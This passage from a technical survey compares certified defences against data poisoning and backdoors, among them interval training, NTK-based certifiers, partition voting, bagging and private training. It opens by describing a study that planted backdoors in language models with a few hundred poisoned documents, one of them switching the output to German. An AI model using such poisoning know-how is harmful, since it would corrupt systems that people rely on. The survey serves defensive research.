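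Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment in a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, using a different backdoor, which switches the output from English to German. They also tested fine-tuning, where the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Both backdoors in the pretraining experiments are simple, and more complex behaviour might take more poisoned documents. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the backdoors survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they call earlier evidence on this inconclusive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, so a certificate that covered all of training might hold where one that stopped earlier would fail.

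### The order of the data

Sosnin and colleagues note that AGT could relax its assumptions of fixed initial weights, data order and training settings, but this would require more computation and give looser bounds.

The fixed order is a stronger assumption than it looks, especially for removal. Suppose a program cuts a list of 12 examples into three batches of four. If someone deletes example 2, the usual program moves everything after it up by one place:

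| | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |
| Ordinary retraining | 1, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10, 11, 12 |
| Retraining that AGT covers | 1, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 | 9, 10, 11, 12 |

Deleting one example has changed all three batches. If the program also shuffles, the same seed generally gives a completely different order for 11 examples than for 12. AGT instead leaves a gap where the example was and averages over the rest of that batch. So if the certificate is used for deletion requests, as proposed, it guarantees the same prediction after retraining only if the retraining leaves the gaps in place.

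The order of training batches can matter a great deal in practice. In *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026), a new batch order shifted the loss on unseen text by about 0.5 nats (the usual unit for the loss of a language model), while tiny changes to the state of the training run shifted it by less than 0.06.

The number of training steps must also be fixed. This rules out stopping once accuracy reaches some target, as many developers do, because poisoned data can change when that happens.

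### One seed is a poor guide to another

*An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) reports four language-model runs on noisy data that differed only in their random seed. In two runs the loss rose sharply and stayed high, while the other two remained stable. On clean data, none of 20 seeds failed. Whether bad data ruins a run can therefore depend on the seed, so a certificate for one stable run would not protect runs with other seeds.

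Certificates against altered test inputs vary just as much. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST, all about 99.5% accurate. At one size of pixel change, a leading verifier proved an average of 54% of the test images robust, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points between seeds. FullCert's results on Two-Moons also varied widely between seeds at the larger radii.

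A certificate that covers only one training run may be enough for a developer who deploys the model from that run. But on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights changed about one prediction in ten, so a certified prediction can still depend on which random weights training started from.

### Real numbers and GPUs

The proofs behind these certificates are about real numbers, but computers round. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(100{,}000{,}000 + 1) - 100{,}000{,}000$ gives 0, while $(100{,}000{,}000 - 100{,}000{,}000) + 1$ gives 1. A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and for speed it often adds their results in whatever order they finish, so the same program with the same seed can give slightly different weights each time it runs.

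*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that three training runs of a billion-parameter model, with the same seed, code and type of GPU, differed after one step in at least 93 of their 99 blocks of weights. The relative difference was only a few millionths, but training amplifies such differences. When Summers and Dinneen varied only the rounding behaviour of a standard GPU library, their CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on 10.5% of the test images.

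Developers can switch this behaviour off. Doing so made the library's operations about 15% slower in Summers and Dinneen's tests, and Speck and Shepard got bit-for-bit identical weights on two different machines. The seed then determines the trained weights, but the computer still rounds. Lorenz and colleagues acknowledge that FullCert's implementation isn't strictly sound because of rounding, but expect the effect to be negligible. Rounding does sometimes matter at test time. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose rounding errors, on which 3% of verification tools' verdicts were wrong.

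The standard remedy is to round the lower end of every interval down and the upper end up, and to widen the intervals enough to cover rounding in the training run itself. This extra width grows during training, just as the rest of the interval does. At 10% per step, as in the one-weight example, a rounding error of $6 \times 10^{-8}$ grows to 0.6 in about 170 steps. The 16-bit format that Speck and Shepard used is much coarser, so a single rounding can change a value by up to 0.4%. By comparison, FullCert's attacker on MNIST-1-7 could change each pixel by only 0.0001.

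Loose bounds give some accidental protection against rounding errors, because a box far wider than the reachable weights probably also contains the slightly different weights that rounding produces. An exact certificate has no such margin, so it depends more on accurate arithmetic.

Decision trees avoid nearly all of this, because their learner uses whole-number counts, which are the same whatever order the examples are counted in, and Antidote keeps every test that ties for best. To do the same for a network, a certifier would have to track every possible rounding of every sum through thousands of training steps, each of which depends on the one before.

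## Does it help to replace the network by a kernel model?

The network certifiers described so far follow the training run, which causes most of their difficulties. A group at the Technical University of Munich instead certifies an idealised network with infinitely wide layers. Training such a network amounts to solving one convex problem, so a certifier can describe the solution without following the training run.

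### Training at infinite width

Close to its initial weights $\theta_0$, a network is approximately linear in its weights:

$$f(x,\theta) \approx f(x,\theta_0) + \nabla_\theta f(x,\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0)$$

The gradient on the right has one entry per weight, and it depends on $x$ but not on $\theta$. Its entries therefore act as fixed features of $x$, and training only sets each feature's coefficient. In a narrow network, this approximation fails once the weights have moved some distance. In a wide one, each weight needs to move only a little, because many small changes add up to the required change in the output. In the limit of infinite width, the features don't change at all during training.

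A learner that is linear in fixed features needs to know only how similar each pair of inputs is. The *neural tangent kernel* (NTK) measures this similarity, averaged over the random initial weights:

$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\langle \nabla_\theta f(x_i,\theta),\, \nabla_\theta f(x_j,\theta)\rangle\big]$$

Explicit formulas for $Q$ exist for many architectures, so we can compute it without building the infinite network. For 20 training examples, $Q$ is a 20-by-20 table of numbers, however many layers the network has.

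Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, built the first certifier on this idea, QPCert. They rely on an earlier theorem about infinitely wide networks trained with the hinge loss and a penalty on the last layer's weights. Such a network converges to the same classifier as a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of linear classifier, that uses the NTK as its measure of similarity. The SVM gives a test input $t$ the score

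$$p_t = \sum_i y_i\,\alpha_i\,Q_{ti}$$

where each label $y_i$ is 1 or −1 and the sign of the score is the predicted class. Training sets the coefficients $\alpha_i$, which lie between 0 and a constant $C$ that the developer chooses.

Suppose (this example is our own) three training examples have labels 1, 1 and −1, and their similarities to the test input are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. If $C = 0.1$ and every coefficient equals $C$, the score is $0.1\,(0.9+0.5-0.2) = 0.12$. Flipping the second label only lowers the score to 0.02, but flipping the first lowers it to −0.06, which changes the prediction. In general, changing a label also changes the coefficients, and the certifier has to account for that.

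### From attacker and learner to a single program

The attacker chooses a dataset, and the learner then solves its own optimisation problem on it. Nested problems like this are hard even when both parts are linear. Gosch and colleagues remove the inner one by writing down what must be true once the SVM has finished training. Call $y_i\,p_i$ the margin of training example $i$. At the optimum,

- if the margin is above 1, then $\alpha_i = 0$;
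- if it is exactly 1, then $\alpha_i$ may be anything from 0 to $C$;
- if it is below 1, then $\alpha_i = C$.

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Because the SVM's training problem is convex, coefficients are optimal exactly when they satisfy these conditions. The certifier can therefore replace training with the conditions and solve a single problem. It searches over all allowed datasets, and all coefficients that meet the conditions, for the score that lies furthest towards the other class. If even that score keeps its sign, the prediction is robust.

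Encoding the conditions takes two yes-or-no variables per labelled example, plus a third if labels can be flipped. With label flips, 20 labelled examples need 60 variables, regardless of the network's depth or the length of training. The exact encoding of gradient training described two sections ago needed about 4 million for a network with two layers of 20 units trained for 1,000 steps.

### Why labels are exact and features are not

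Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, apply the method to label flips, in a certifier called LabelCert. Labels don't enter the formula for $Q$, so the kernel stays constant under this attack. The only difficulty is the product of a possibly flipped label $\tilde y_i$ and its coefficient. LabelCert replaces the product with a variable $z_i$ and four linear inequalities:

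$$z_i \le \alpha_i, \qquad z_i \ge -\alpha_i, \qquad \alpha_i - z_i \le C(1-\tilde y_i), \qquad \alpha_i + z_i \le C(1+\tilde y_i)$$

The constraints force $z_i = \alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i = 1$ and $z_i = -\alpha_i$ when $\tilde y_i = -1$. These are the McCormick envelopes that Sosnin and colleagues used as an approximation, but they are exact here because a label is always at one end of its range.

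If the attacker changes features, the kernel itself changes, so the program contains products of a coefficient and a kernel entry that can both vary continuously. QPCert computes a lower and an upper bound on each kernel entry and lets the product $\alpha_j Q_{ij}$ take any value between $\alpha_j Q^L_{ij}$ and $\alpha_j Q^U_{ij}$. This is sound, but it ignores how the kernel entries depend on each other. For a linear kernel in one dimension, take a poisoned example $x$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and two clean examples at 1 and −1. The kernel entries between $x$ and the clean examples are $x$ and $-x$, which always add up to 0, but the separate bounds allow sums from −0.2 to 0.2.

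The box is at least computed only once. It doesn't widen with every training step, as a box of weights does.

### Results for changed features

The programs grow with the number of labels, so both papers chose tasks with few of them. In node classification, the data is a single graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, and only some of its nodes have labels. A graph neural network combines each node's features with those of its neighbours before classifying it. QPCert's experiments used these graphs:

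| Graph | Classes | Labelled nodes per class | Unlabelled nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-MLb (citations) | 2 | 10 | 1,215 |
| WikiCSb (Wikipedia articles) | 2 | 10 | 4,640 |
| Cora-ML (citations) | 7 | 20 | 2,925 |
| CSBM (artificial) | 2 | 40 | 120 |

On Cora-MLb and WikiCSb, QPCert certified some predictions even when the attacker could slightly change the features of every labelled node. A certificate designed for arbitrary replacement of examples cannot prove anything in that case. All the graph networks had higher certified accuracy than an ordinary feed-forward network, which ignores the links.

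In another experiment on Cora-MLb, the attacker could change 10% of the *unlabelled* nodes. The feed-forward network isn't trained on those nodes, so the attack can't affect it. Nearly all the graph networks still had higher certified accuracy than the feed-forward network for changes of up to 0.1. QPCert also covers backdoors by widening the bounds on the similarity between the test node and the training nodes.

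GIN and GraphSAGE consistently had the lowest certified accuracy of the graph networks. Gosch and colleagues point out that both add up features, while the others average them. SGC, a graph network without ReLUs, often did best, but they suspect this is partly because QPCert's bounds are tighter for linear networks. Their direct attacks on the SVM came close to the certified limit for small changes but fell further short of it for larger ones.

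### Results for flipped labels

LabelCert has no such gap, so its rankings reflect the models themselves. With 20 labels on Cora-MLb, a 5% budget allows one flip. At that budget, LabelCert certified 79.1% of the test nodes as correct and robust for APPNP, which spreads its predictions along the links, compared with 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for the feed-forward network. With four flips, it certified no predictions for any architecture.

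Those figures allow the attacker a different set of flips for each test node. A *collective* certificate bounds all the test nodes jointly, with a single set of flips. This adds one yes-or-no variable per test node, and the real graphs' test sets were samples of 50 nodes. The table shows the share of predictions that no attacker can change in this setting:

| Architecture | Cora-MLb, 5% | Cora-MLb, 10% | Citeseerb, 5% | Citeseerb, 10% | CSBM, 5% | CSBM, 10% |
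|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN (averages neighbours) | 86.4% | 55.6% | 65.6% | 50.0% | 85.7% | 67.0% |
| SGC (GCN without ReLUs) | 88.8% | 63.2% | 69.2% | 50.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| APPNP | 89.6% | 62.4% | 69.6% | 50.8% | 83.6% | 60.8% |
| GCN Skip-PC (re-adds the input) | 84.4% | 58.0% | 81.2% | 59.2% | 90.6% | 82.0% |
| GraphSAGE | 80.4% | 56.8% | 75.2% | 55.2% | 85.5% | 64.7% |
| Feed-forward | 66.0% | 44.0% | 65.2% | 43.2% | 76.1% | 50.7% |

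No graph network is best in every case, and many of the differences between them are smaller than the variation between seeds. Across all the datasets, SGC ranked at least as high as GCN, and adding layers to networks with skip connections either made little difference to robustness or reduced it.

On Cora-MLb, the collective share levels off for a while as the number of flips grows. For SGC, it falls by 25.6 percentage points from one flip to two, but by only 0.8 from four to five. Sabanayagam and colleagues found this plateau with several architectures and datasets and don't know its cause. One possibility is that the attacker can fairly easily push every prediction into the same class. Nodes that were already in that class, about half of them, would then keep their predictions until the attacker has enough flips to swap the two classes.

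The two-class experiments are small enough to check by brute force. Twenty labels with two classes allow $2^{20}$ labellings, about a million, and an SVM with 20 examples trains almost instantly. The paper calls enumeration infeasible beyond one or two flips, but that is true only of larger problems. The multi-class experiments include cases too large for brute force. Citeseer has six classes with 20 labelled nodes each, so there are about $6\times10^{13}$ ways to flip six of those 120 labels.

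### Scaling to image datasets

Solving LabelCert's program takes exponential time in the worst case. In the three-example calculation above, sorting the flips by their effect on the score would be enough to find the worst ones, because every coefficient stays at $C$ and each flip changes the score by a fixed amount. Sorting is also enough with a regression loss, because the prediction is then a fixed weighted sum of the labels.

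In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) found conditions under which the exact label certificate takes only polynomial time. Their version, ScaLabelCert, handles MNIST and CIFAR-10. They also used it on ensembles whose members train on separate parts of the data. The usual certificate for such an ensemble assumes that one flipped label can change any member's vote, whereas ScaLabelCert computes how many flips each vote can withstand. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of 10 members certified with ScaLabelCert tolerated up to 26.5% more flips, in the median over the test set, than an ensemble of 1,000 members certified the usual way.

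### Does the certificate hold for a real network?

Sosnin and colleagues object that the kernel model matches the network exactly only in the limit of infinite width, so the guarantees may be incomplete for a finite one. Both kernel papers acknowledge the limitation. If the narrowest layer has $w$ units, they state that the outputs of the network and the SVM differ by

$$O\!\left(\frac{\ln w}{\sqrt{w}}\right) \quad\text{with probability}\quad 1-e^{-\Omega(w)}$$

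The difference approaches 0 and the probability approaches 1 as the network gets wider. Sabanayagam and colleagues add that the certificate is incomplete if a finite network isn't wide enough.

A certificate for the SVM can be wrong about the finite network. Suppose the SVM's score can't fall below 0.02 under any allowed attack, and the network's score may differ from the SVM's by up to 0.05. The SVM's prediction is robust, but the network's score could drop to −0.03, which would change its prediction. The certificate would then be unsound for the network, not just incomplete.

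A certifier could require the SVM's worst score to exceed the largest possible difference between the two models. The bound above doesn't give that difference, because it leaves out a constant factor. The bound also shrinks slowly with width, as $\ln w/\sqrt w$ falls only from 0.22 at a width of 1,000 to 0.014 at a width of a million. The reported experiments don't measure the difference either, because all their results come from training the SVM, at infinite width.

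Networks of ordinary width can behave differently from the limit. The one-bit changes that altered about a tenth of the predictions on CIFAR-10 would have no effect in the kernel model, because its training problem has a single solution whatever the initial weights. This helps certification, since the guarantee doesn't depend on a random seed, but it also means the kernel model leaves out one of the main reasons real networks are fragile. Its hidden layers also don't learn new features.

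The objection doesn't apply if the developer deploys the SVM itself. LabelCert is then exact and QPCert is sound, with no assumption about network width. A developer who needs a finite network could instead use Sosnin and colleagues' exact encoding of the gradient steps, if the model is small enough.

### Labels and links in finite graph networks

In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) certify an ensemble of finite graph networks instead of a kernel model. Their method, ST-GPA, covers changes to labels, links or both. They describe the earlier certificates as limited to networks of infinite width, and LabelCert as limited to 100 to 200 labels. They say ScaLabelCert scales further but loses some accuracy.

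To defend against label flips, ST-GPA divides the labels into $k$ groups, trains one network per group and takes a vote among the networks. A node's features, which the attacker can't change here, determine its group, so one flipped label affects at most one vote. If 60 of 80 networks vote for one class and 20 for another, 19 flips can't change the outcome.

This is difficult on graphs because they have so few labels. In this experiment, Cora-ML has 843 training labels for seven classes, so each of the 80 groups gets about 10. An ensemble of GCNs trained on these groups is only about 40% accurate, compared with 79% for a single GCN trained on all the labels. ST-GPA therefore generates extra labels for each group. It spreads the group's known labels along the links, trains a network on the result, and adds that network's most confident predictions as labels. This process uses only the group's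 own labels, so the guarantee still holds. The ensemble's accuracy rises to around 80%.

For attacks on links, ST-GPA divides the links into as many as 800 groups, which leaves each network with a graph that has almost no links. It then adds links between nodes that probably belong to the same class. The resulting ensembles are about 76% accurate, only a little better than a feed-forward network, which is 68% to 74% accurate on the four main datasets and immune to attacks on links because it doesn't use links. When the attacker may change both labels and links, the smaller graphs allow only about 10 groups, and hardly any predictions can be certified against even one change.

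Generating labels and links this way works only if neighbours tend to belong to the same class. On artificial graphs, it started to help when about 60% of links joined nodes of the same class. The label certificate scales to a graph of 169,343 papers, but generating links for a graph that size takes too much computation.

On the two-class version of Cora-ML, ST-GPA certified 66.5% of predictions as correct and robust when 5% of labels could be wrong, and LabelCert certified 68.7%. When 10% of labels could be wrong, ST-GPA certified 36.2% and LabelCert 32.6%. ST-GPA can certify more predictions even though it is incomplete and LabelCert is exact, because they certify different models. LabelCert finds exactly how robust one infinitely wide network is, while ST-GPA certifies an ensemble of small networks, which can be more robust.

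## Can a network be certified without following its training?

A vote among many networks, like the one in ST-GPA, can be certified without analysing how the networks train, as long as we know how many of them an attacker can influence. Other methods add random noise to the data or to the training algorithm, which limits the effect of any one example. All of these methods treat training as a black box, so they avoid the problem of weight bounds that widen at every step. However, their guarantees cover an ensemble or a noisy training procedure, not the single network that the developer might otherwise have trained.

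### One group of examples for each network

Levine and Feizi (2020) introduced Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the method that ST-GPA adapts to graphs. DPA likewise trains one network on each of $k$ groups of examples and takes a vote. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns each example into a whole number, determines the groups. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values and take the remainder after dividing by $k$. If classes tie in the vote, the one with the lowest number wins.

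An example's group depends only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example changes only one group and at most one vote.

Suppose that 160 of 250 networks vote for class A, 60 for class B and 30 for other classes. The attacker does most damage by turning votes for A into votes for B, which narrows the gap by two each time. After 49 changes A still leads by 111 to 109, and after 50 the vote is tied at 110. The prediction withstands 50 changes if A comes first in the numbering and 49 if B does. In general, if the winner has $n_A$ votes and another class has $n_B$, the number is

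$$\left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where $t$ is 1 if B wins ties and 0 if A does. The certificate is the smallest of these numbers over all the other classes. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the new example may land in a different group, so this vote withstands only 24 or 25 replacements.

The argument works for any deterministic learner, whatever its architecture, loss or number of steps. It also holds when deleting an example shifts all the later ones in its group into different batches, because this affects only that group's network, whose vote is already counted as lost. Levine and Feizi sort each group before training and fix a random seed for each network, so an unchanged group always produces the same network.

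If the attacker can change only labels, the images are trustworthy, so a variant called SS-DPA lets every network learn from all the images but only from the labels in its own group. The table shows how many changes the predictions for at least half of the test images withstood. The last column gives results from an earlier method by Rosenfeld and colleagues, which simulates random noise on the labels of a linear model.

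| Dataset | Additions or deletions, DPA | Label flips, SS-DPA | Label flips, Rosenfeld and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | over 500 | over 600 | under 200 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9 | over 300 | 175 |
| Traffic signs, 43 classes | 20 | 176 | – |

On MNIST, SS-DPA classified over 93% of the test images correctly without an attack, compared with less than 60% for the earlier method. The difference between 9 and 300 on CIFAR-10 is probably because a network can learn little from a small share of the photographs, while in SS-DPA each network uses all of them.

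### How many networks the data can support

Even a unanimous vote of $k$ networks withstands at most $k/2$ changes. A stronger certificate needs more networks, which leaves each with less data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) estimates that the largest number of networks that preserves accuracy is the size of the dataset divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If a network needs 5,000 photographs to become reasonably accurate, a dataset of 50,000 supports 10 networks, which withstand at most five changes. A network can learn the handwritten digits in MNIST from far fewer examples, so the certificates on that dataset are much larger.

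*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that this ratio limits every defence, not just voting. If the conjecture holds, DPA with the most data-efficient learner is already optimal up to a constant factor. Large improvements would then require learners that need fewer examples, perhaps by starting from pretrained weights.

Several later methods improve on the constant:

- *Finite aggregation*, from *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), lets the groups overlap in a fixed pattern. Each example then reaches several networks out of a larger total. These networks rarely all vote for the winning class, so the attacker gains less from each example than the plain count assumes.
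- *Run-off election*, by Rezaei and colleagues (2023), adds a second round of voting between the two leading classes. Networks that had voted for some other class now have to choose between these two, which can widen the winner's lead.
- *Temporal aggregation* groups the data by when the developer collected it. It protects against attackers who start too late or don't keep going for long enough.

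Training many networks costs less than one might expect. The groups together contain each example once, so one pass through all of them takes about as much computation as one pass through the whole dataset with a single network. Predictions cost more, because every network has to run. Wang and Feizi reduce this cost by dividing the width of each layer by $\sqrt k$. The computation in most layers grows with the square of the width, so $k$ narrow networks should cost about as much as a single wide one. They tested this on 1.28 million ImageNet pictures in 1,000 classes, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels:

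| Networks | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 13.6 s |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 29.9 s |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 77.9 s |

With 16 networks, predictions still took almost six times as long, partly because the computation in the final layer, which has 1,000 outputs, shrinks only in proportion to the width. The 16 networks can withstand at most eight changes among 1.28 million images.

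### Random samples and a small chance of error

Bagging trains each network on a random sample instead of a fixed group. Each sample, or "bag", contains $m$ examples drawn from all $N$, with repeats allowed, and the networks vote as before. Statisticians developed the technique to improve accuracy. Jia, Cao and Gong (2020) showed in *Intrinsic Certified Robustness of Bagging against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also gives a poisoning certificate.

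If the attacker replaces $n$ examples, the chance that a bag contains at least one of them is

$$q = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)^m$$

At worst, every such bag turns a vote for the winner into a vote for the runner-up, so the prediction is safe if the winner's vote share exceeds the runner-up's by more than $2q$. With 60,000 images, bags of 100, and vote shares of 80% and 10%, the certificate covers 257 replacements. With bags of 1,000 and the same shares, it covers only 25, although networks trained on ten times the data would probably agree more often.

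These shares refer to all $60{,}000^{100}$ possible bags, so the developer estimates them by training a few thousand networks, counting their votes and computing a confidence interval for each share. The certificate uses the less favourable end of each interval. The guarantee is probabilistic because there is a small chance that the sample was misleading and the certificate is false. The developer sets this chance in advance, and poisoning can't raise it, since the confidence interval is valid for any dataset. DPA has no such uncertainty because it has only $k$ groups and counts every vote. Levine and Feizi also report that DPA's median certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 are larger than bagging's.

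### Adding noise to the training data

The bagging certificate counts every bag with a poisoned example as lost, even if the attacker changed that example only slightly. Adding noise can recover some of these bags. Suppose the attacker moves an image by a distance of 1 (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes), and the developer adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 to every pixel before training. Many noisy copies of the altered image could equally well have come from the original, so the chance that a network trained on that image votes for a given class differs by at most 0.68 between the two versions. For a distance of 2, the limit is 0.95, so the noise hardly helps.

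Researchers first used this technique, called randomized smoothing, against altered test inputs. RAB, by Weber and colleagues, applies it to training by adding Gaussian noise to the whole dataset, without using bags. BagFlip (2022) is by Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, the last two of whom had earlier built Antidote with Drews. It combines bags with random changes to some of the pixels and labels, and it also changes the test input at random, so it covers backdoors. Its guarantee assumes a limit on how many features the attacker changes, but not on how much each one changes. It works only for features with a fixed list of values, such as black and white.

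Rose and Oprea generalise these methods. Their framework lets the developer choose a sampling scheme and separate kinds of noise for the features, labels and test input, and then works out the certificate for that combination. It relies on *f-divergences*, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. The certificate takes three steps:

1. For each possible number $s$ of poisoned examples in a bag, find a limit $\delta$ on how much the noisy bag can differ from a noisy clean one.
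2. Average these limits, weighting each by the probability of drawing $s$ poisoned examples.
3. Find the vote shares that are worst for the winner among all those within the averaged limit. If the winner still leads, the prediction is certified.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and changes of at most $\epsilon$, the average is

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{m} \binom{m}{s} \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{s} \left(1-\frac{n}{N}\right)^{m-s} \delta\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{s}}{\sigma}\right)$$

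The simplest divergence is the largest difference in the probability of any event, which gave 0.68 and 0.95 above. With 300 poisoned images out of 60,000, bags of 100, $\epsilon = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, its average over bags is 0.28, compared with 0.39 for bagging without noise. The winner therefore needs a lead of 57 percentage points instead of 79, though training on noisy images may also reduce its actual lead. Rose and Oprea combine many hockey-stick divergences, which gives tighter certificates than this one alone. For a backdoor, they replace $\epsilon\sqrt s$ with $\sqrt{\epsilon^2 s + \epsilon_{\text{te}}^2}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{te}}$ limits the change to the test input.

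Each MNIST experiment used 10,000 trained networks and each CIFAR-10 experiment used 1,000, with the chance of any false certificate on the whole test set fixed at 0.1%. The biggest gain was against backdoors on MNIST-1-7, where the attacker could move each poisoned image and the test image by a distance of 1. The framework kept certified accuracy above 45% with 2% of the training images (about 260) poisoned, while RAB could certify nothing useful once more than 0.5% were poisoned.

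Sampling explains most of this difference. RAB trains on all 260 poisoned images at once, so its noise has to grow with $\sqrt{260} \approx 16$ times the attacker's change. Noise 16 times as large as the change would make the digits unrecognisable. A bag of 100 contains about two poisoned images on average, so its noise only has to grow with $\sqrt 2$ times the change.

Noise helped less in the other experiments. Without an attack, plain bagging was always the most accurate. On MNIST with $\sigma = 0.5$, noise made the certificates much larger than plain bagging's when the attacker could move each image by a distance of 1, but they were nearly the same at a distance of 2, as expected from the figure of 0.95. Adding noise to the labels improved the certificates only on two-class problems. An image stays recognisable when many of its hundreds of pixels change a little, whereas an example has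 only one label to learn from.

### Adding noise to the training algorithm

AGT's certificates can help make predictions private, and private training can also help certify a network, because a differentially private learner limits the influence of every training example, including a poisoned one. The usual private training algorithm, DP-SGD, draws a random batch at each step, caps the length of each example's gradient, and adds Gaussian noise to the sum of the gradients. Because training is random, the developer again takes a vote among many trained networks.

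Let $\eta$ be the privacy level, which the literature usually writes as $\varepsilon$. If $T$ and $T'$ differ in one example, a private learner satisfies

$$\Pr[L(T)(x) = c] \;\le\; e^{\eta}\, \Pr[L(T')(x) = c] + \delta$$

for every class $c$, where $\delta$ is now a small probability. Take $\eta = 0.1$, $\delta = 0$, and vote shares of 80% and 10%. After one change, the winner still has at least $80\% \times e^{-0.1} \approx 72\%$, and the runner-up has at most 11%. *Group privacy* extends the rule to $n$ changes by making them one at a time, which multiplies $\eta$ by $n$ when $\delta$ is zero. The winner keeps its lead as long as $0.8\,e^{-0.1n} > 0.1\,e^{0.1n}$, which holds for up to 10 changes.

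Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, get larger certificates by using a *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\eta$, instead of a single $(\eta, \delta)$ pair. Software from the privacy field can combine the profiles of thousands of training steps and of noise on the test input, so the method also covers backdoors. They analyse $n$ changes directly instead of one at a time, and treat each split into additions and deletions separately. They also found that Liu and colleagues (2023), in deriving an earlier certificate, overlooked that $n$ poisoned examples can shift the sum of the gradients $n$ times as far as one can, which would make the earlier certificates too large.

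In their settings, each step behaves almost like plain Gaussian noise, which gives a simple estimate of how far a certificate reaches. On CIFAR-10 they used batches of 128 from 50,000 images, noise of 3 times the maximum gradient length, and eight epochs, or 3,125 steps. One added example then shifts the outcome by

$$\sqrt{3125} \times \frac{128}{50{,}000} \times \frac{1}{3} \approx 0.048$$

standard deviations. A class with 90% of the votes is 1.28 standard deviations from losing its majority, so it withstands about 26 additions or deletions. Training for four times as long would halve that number. The attacker's influence still accumulates during training, but it grows with the square root of the number of steps, whereas the boxes in interval training can grow exponentially.

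Saxena and colleagues also extend DPA to backdoors by adding noise to the test input. An attacker who makes $n$ changes to the training data controls a share $n/k$ of the $k$ networks' votes. The trigger can also affect the other votes, but the noise limits how much.

Certifying DP-SGD takes a lot of computation. Each network draws its batches from the full dataset, so a vote among 1,000 networks takes 1,000 ordinary training runs, and the same is true of RAB. Bagging takes much less computation. With bags of 100, Rose and Oprea's 10,000 MNIST networks together process a million examples per epoch, about 17 times as many as a single network trained on the full dataset. Saxena and colleagues note that the runs can be done in parallel before deployment, and acknowledge that robustness guarantees can reduce accuracy.

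### Comparison with the interval methods

In the MNIST comparison where DPA beat AGT at every number of label flips, Sosnin and colleagues took the DPA results from a graph in Levine and Feizi's paper. That graph shows SS-DPA, the variant that assumes the images are clean. The comparison is still fair in this respect, because AGT also relied on clean images to reduce each one to 32 features. The ensemble had 3,000 networks, so each had about 20 labels.

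They reply that the two methods serve different purposes. DPA produces a robust learner, while AGT measures how sensitive an existing training algorithm is. AGT could also be used to study the robustness of other defences. It needs one model instead of 3,000, and the developer can deploy that model as it is. This helps someone who has to assess an existing network, or who lacks the resources to store and run thousands of them. But AGT's certificates often require short training and gradient clipping, so its model isn't entirely ordinary either.

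Lorenz and colleagues compared FullCert with BagFlip on different datasets and found that each works under its own threat model but not under the other's. BagFlip allows large changes to a few features or labels, while FullCert allows tiny changes to every feature. Even tiny changes to every pixel of an MNIST image count as 784 changed features for BagFlip. Turning one black pixel white is a change of 1, 10,000 times FullCert's limit on MNIST-1-7. FullCert's guarantee is certain and applies to a single network, while BagFlip's holds with high probability and requires about 1,000 networks. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that a direct comparison is impossible and that both approaches are worth pursuing.

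Gaussian noise allows a closer comparison, because RAB limits the total distance between the original and the poisoned training sets. FullCert's attacker can change 784 pixels in each of nearly 10,000 images by 0.0001, which adds up to a distance of at most

$$0.0001 \times \sqrt{784 \times 10{,}000} = 0.28$$

if pixel values run from 0 to 1. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate that RAB reported for this pair of digits was 2. At least for some test images, then, noise on the training data had already certified total changes several times larger than those in FullCert's main experiment, though only with high probability and for an ensemble.

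### Fine-tuning and language models

Saxena and colleagues use a form of fine-tuning that starts from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, so their certificates for MNIST and CIFAR-10 assume that nobody poisoned ImageNet. In natural language processing, Sun, Sen and Ruan (2024) developed CROWD, which uses randomized smoothing to provide a certified defence against backdoors.

To withstand the 250 poisoned documents with which Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor, pretraining a large language model with DPA would take at least 500 models, even if they all agreed. Dividing the 260 billion tokens of the study's largest training run among them would leave each with about half a billion, less than a tenth of what the study's smallest model trained on.
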